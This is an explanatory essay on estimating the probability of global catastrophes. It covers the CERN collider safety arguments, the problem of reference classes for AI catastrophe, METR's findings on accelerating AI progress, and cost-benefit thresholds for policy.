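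CERN's next safety case, in 2008, had several layers. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this design because each layer covers the possible failure of the one before, but they thought the report should not be the final word. With the world's population at 6.5 billion, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a total risk of about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster if it did fail would have to be below about 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for assuming it was that low.

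Independent checking was also difficult. About half of the world's particle physicists use CERN, and all five members of its safety group worked in its theory division. According to Johnson, one CERN theorist who worked on a safety report called the reviews "a foregone conclusion".

### Can the formula inflate any risk?

Critics worry that the formula makes everything look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks balance out. This means the formula need not change everyday decisions, but it does not show what probability to use when an argument fails.

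That number largely determines the answer. The table keeps the stated risk at 1 in a billion and the chance of error at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong | Revised risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

An argument's conclusion can be true even if the argument is wrong, so when an argument fails, a reader should fall back on the remaining evidence. For the pencil, that evidence leaves a negligible risk, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to do such damage. For a collider, the risk depends on how strong the other safety arguments are, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what number to use. The formula shows that an estimate of one in a billion may be far too low, but it does not establish that the true figure is one in a million.

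Additional arguments can lower the figure again. If two independent arguments each fail once in 1,000 times, both will fail together only once in a million, which reduces the contribution from error in the original example to one in a billion. But if a tenth of each argument's failures come from a shared mistake, such as a wrong theory of gravity, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times, and the contribution will be one in 10 million.

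Ord and colleagues also consider that their own method could be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula matters most when someone states an extremely low risk and a serious critic estimates a much higher one. Fouchier estimated that his influenza laboratory would have less than one escape in 33 billion years. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 0.01% a year, has even a 1% chance of being right, the risk rises to about one in a million a year, about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

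For higher estimates, allowing for error can raise or lower the result. If someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% but has a one in five chance of being wrong, the revised estimate is 6% if the risk in that case is 10%, and 4.2% if it is 1%.

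## Whether AI catastrophe has a reference class

When a safety argument may be wrong, a forecaster needs other evidence, usually how often similar things have happened. A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new one that their frequency can be used as its probability. To estimate a driver's chance of an accident, for example, a car insurer might use the accident rate among drivers of the same age in the same city. It is disputed whether any set of past events can serve as a reference class for a catastrophe caused by AI.

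### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) are concerned with governments' use of forecasts, because governments need to justify burdensome policies to the people they affect. For example, a government that restricts the open release of AI models should be able to explain the probability behind the restriction. They don't object to forecasting as research or as a guide for private companies. They see three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: counting past cases, deducing the answer from a theory, or appealing to the forecaster's own judgement.

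Counting past events works less well when the new event is less like them. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggests that a Greek exit could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

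Good theory helps scientists estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from data on thousands of much smaller ones, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable data or theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and do not address loss of control.

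That leaves forecasters' judgements, which differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot settle such disagreements because scores barely penalise people who overestimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. For the other to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score (based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), or about a trillion under the Brier score.

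These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. The forecasters would differ only on the 1,000 or so questions with true probabilities below 1%, so a test made up entirely of unlikely events could need only about 1,000 questions. But it is hard to find 1,000 unlikely events that resemble extinction caused by AI, which is the reference class problem again.

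Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to stay near the top of their range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster expects the best score by stating the average of the range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1% should say about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range but is also the right probability to use for a bet.

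### What the numbers are still good for

Defenders of these forecasts reply that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but in vaguer words. A "negligible" risk may mean 1 in 100 to one person and 1 in a billion to another. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. They say 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, their disagreement with her would have been easy to miss.

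Stating probabilities as numbers can also reveal contradictions within one person's views. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day at 1%. They also say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk makes the chance of extinction at least 1 in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. The contradiction would be hard to notice if they had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that a blackout would be "worrying".

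Another argument is that numbers make forecasters accountable. This works for forecasts of AI progress, which can soon be checked, but in the tournament, accuracy on such questions had almost no relationship to estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI progress is worth forecasting if the questions are meaningful. They agree with a 96% forecast on the website Metaculus that machines will match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defines human intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they think is a poor guide to effects on jobs.

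Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion is harder to defend. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that fit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is itself a claim about an unknown risk, though they promise to argue for it in a later essay. They reply in a footnote that people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who must justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

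Another reader pointed out that an estimate of asteroid risk usually leaves out human attempts to deflect the asteroid, so it gives the risk if people did nothing. AI has no such baseline, because people create the hazard and companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary development. A low forecast may therefore mean that the forecaster sees little danger, or that they see great danger but expect people to deal with it. Only the second supports spending more on prevention, so a forecast is much more useful when the forecaster states which safeguards they assume, as in the Delphi study.

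### Trying several reference classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, accepts that superhuman AI is unprecedented but argues that it still belongs, at least loosely, to several classes of past events. Depending on how they are interpreted and combined, these give a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI will cause human extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff offers this as a starting point to adjust in the light of other arguments. Five of the classes give estimates of extinction risk over 50 years:

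| Reference class | What the estimate uses | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species or genera that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons and others | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | No extinctions so far | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
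| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, and a limit for cancer risk | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |

A sixth class, governments and corporations, concerns how much of the world's resources AI might control. Estimates from all the classes that bear on this question range from 5% to 60%, far above those for extinction. A forecast of "AI takeover" can therefore be much higher than a forecast of extinction without contradicting it.

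The extinction estimates depend heavily on what belongs in each class. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived, so the estimate is 50% if humans are the only example of a newly intelligent species. But chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled what happens to them, so intelligence alone may not be enough to give a species control. Freitas-Groff therefore also divides the 50% among the eight species of great ape, which gives 6.3%, or among 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead of species gives 67% for humans alone, or 17% when divided among the four genera of great apes.

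All these figures also depend on treating humanity as a typical victim. Unlike mammoths, people can notice the danger and respond to it, and they live on every continent, so the share of animals that died out may overstate the risk. But an AI system far more capable than people might exploit weaknesses that no hunter could.

For earlier inventions, the answer comes almost entirely from the prior. Freitas-Groff uses a standard neutral one, under which n threatening inventions without an extinction give an estimate of

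0.5/(n + 1)

for the next. The figures of 6.3% and 0.61% correspond to about seven and 81 cases, depending on whether the analyst counts broad categories or separate inventions. Another common neutral prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives 1/(n + 2) instead. That raises the two estimates to 11% and 1.2% without any new evidence.

The method of combining the classes makes the largest difference. With the same weights, the ordinary average is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, more than 100 times lower. For only the first two classes in the table, weighted equally, the ordinary average is 3.3% and the geometric mean is 0.19%. As with Bates's event chain, someone who is unsure which class applies should use the ordinary average. But that average depends on the weights, which Freitas-Groff chose by intuition, giving most to the arrival of a more capable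 species. Weights of 10% on the first class and 90% on the second would give 0.7%.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other with the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For instance, someone with a high estimate must give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals, and others can then ask them to justify that.

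Even such a wide range is useful. Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI is not a case of "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which an absurdly small probability of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. The lowest average in the table, 0.005%, is about 1 in 19,000 over 50 years. Per year, that is about 100 times the probability below which planners at Yucca Mountain could ignore an event. Most of the classes also don't support a probability of doom above 50%, so anyone that pessimistic must rely mainly on arguments about AI itself. But the range can't settle the disagreement between the tournament experts and the superforecasters, because their estimates of 3% and 0.38% are both well within it. And it is of little use to someone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks these classes are uninformative about AI.

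### A changing rate is a different problem

Some hazards, like floods on a river whose banks are being built up, have a long record but a changing rate. Others, like super-eruptions, have a thin record but a steady rate. AI catastrophe has no record, and the conditions that determine its probability are changing fast. Waiting for more data would help with the missing record, but the data would soon be out of date.

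According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

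An earlier METR measure, which tracks how long the tasks that AI models can complete would take a person, points the same way. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for newer models, which means growth of about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is also becoming harder to track.

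To see what a changing rate does to a forecast, suppose the yearly rate of AI catastrophes doubles every year. The chance of at least one in any period is then

P = 1 − exp(−Λ)

where Λ is the rate added up over the period. Because the rate halves with each year further back, the whole past adds up to only about 1.4 times the current yearly rate. By the rule of three, a record without a catastrophe would then put the upper bound on the current rate at about two a year, whether the record was ten years long or a hundred. With a constant rate, ten years would give a bound of 0.3 a year. The coming year would also be as risky as the entire past.

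Volcanic eruptions have occurred at a roughly constant rate for 200,000 years, so an eruption during the last ice age is still evidence about the next century.

METR's figure measures the speed of AI progress, not the rate of catastrophes, and better models could also improve defences. Its clearest effect is on when dangerous abilities would arrive. An ability four years away at the old pace would be two years away at twice that pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which would put the same ability between 16 months and about three years away.

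Progress may not stay at the new pace either. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, so better models may speed up the development of their successors. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team had not expected such a large acceleration. If one year of progress can surprise specialists, fitting a curve to recent data is a risky way to forecast the next decade.

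### Which decisions need a probability

Baum (2019) argues in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* that many decisions don't need a careful estimate of the risk. Turning off an unneeded light slightly reduces the risk from global warming, saves money and takes almost no effort, so nobody needs to calculate the probability of a climate catastrophe first. Decisions that trade one serious risk or benefit against another are harder. Restricting advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also deprive society of large benefits, including help with other catastrophic risks. Baum thinks such choices can require quantitative estimates, which analysts can base on near misses, knowledge of mechanisms and expert opinion even without past catastrophes.

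Those numbers need to include severity. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) separates the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, from the probability that its harm passes a given threshold, such as the collapse of civilisation. The second probability depends on how well survivors cope, so an expert on how wars begin may know little about it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (*Existential Risk Assessment*, 2020) broadly agree, but point out that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can contain value judgements. Two people may then agree on every likely consequence and still give different probabilities.

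A simple calculation shows when a better estimate would change a decision. If a catastrophe has probability p and would cost D, a measure that removes a fraction r of the risk is worth its cost C when

p > C/(rD)

Suppose D is $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, and the measure removes a tenth of the risk. The last two columns use the ends of Freitas-Groff's range.

| Cost of the measure | Lowest p that justifies it | If p is 1 in 10,000 | If p is 1 in 6 |
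|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | Worth it | Worth it |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 2 | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Even a range this wide is enough to decide the first and last rows. The other two need a better estimate of p, and all four need an estimate of r, which also has no record to base it on. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would increase the danger, r is negative for that policy and no value of p could justify it.

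### How high stakes lower the bar

The formula also expresses Price's main argument, which he sums up as "big bang, low bar". If D is 1,000 times larger, the probability needed to justify the same measure is 1,000 times smaller. Institutions already adjust their standards of evidence to the harm that errors would do. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a warning about extinction would do so much harm that those who want to dismiss it should have to make the stronger case.

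He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very rough upper limit for acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. This limit is hard to apply because he does not say what would count as one "flight" for AI.

One objection is that a large enough D would justify almost anything. Some people regard extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this leads to Pascal's wager, in which the stake is so large that the evidence no longer matters. Price accepts that this is a real problem but replies that the claimed probabilities of AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks those probabilities are guesses, although Price notes that when a choice cannot be avoided, experts' rough estimates are often all we have.

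Price puts the burden of proof on the opposite side from Narayanan and Kapoor, but they are mostly discussing different decisions. Price's principle is about taking a warning seriously, which can mean only investigating it, and that takes few resources. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with restricting AI development, which would mean giving up a lot. Investigating is closer to the first row of the table and restricting development is closer to the third, so it is consistent to set a low bar for investigating and a much higher bar for restricting.

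Baum adds that analysis is useless if it never reaches the people in charge. Political leaders rarely commission studies of global catastrophe or think in terms of probabilities. One of his solutions is to look for measures that also serve leaders' existing goals. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This approach misses measures that are worth taking against a high risk but have no other benefit.

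### Ranges and single figures

When forecasters disagree by a factor of 1,000, a range reflects their views better than a single figure, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend. In the table, a government that planned for the top of the range would spend $1 trillion, while one that planned for the bottom would not spend even $10 billion. Choosing the ends of the range also takes judgement, since Freitas-Groff's classes include estimates from zero to 67%. A government that simply compared expected costs and benefits would use the average, 3.75%, and would spend $10 billion but not $1 trillion, regardless of how wide the range was.

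The width of the range matters when the government can learn more before it commits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies. If good evidence puts a risk between 3% and 5%, further research is unlikely to change the decision. If the range is 0.01% to 17% with the same average, research could change the decision completely, so there is more reason to pay for it and to choose measures that are easy to reverse. But research takes time, and if the pace of AI progress has doubled, a government that expected four years to investigate may have only two.
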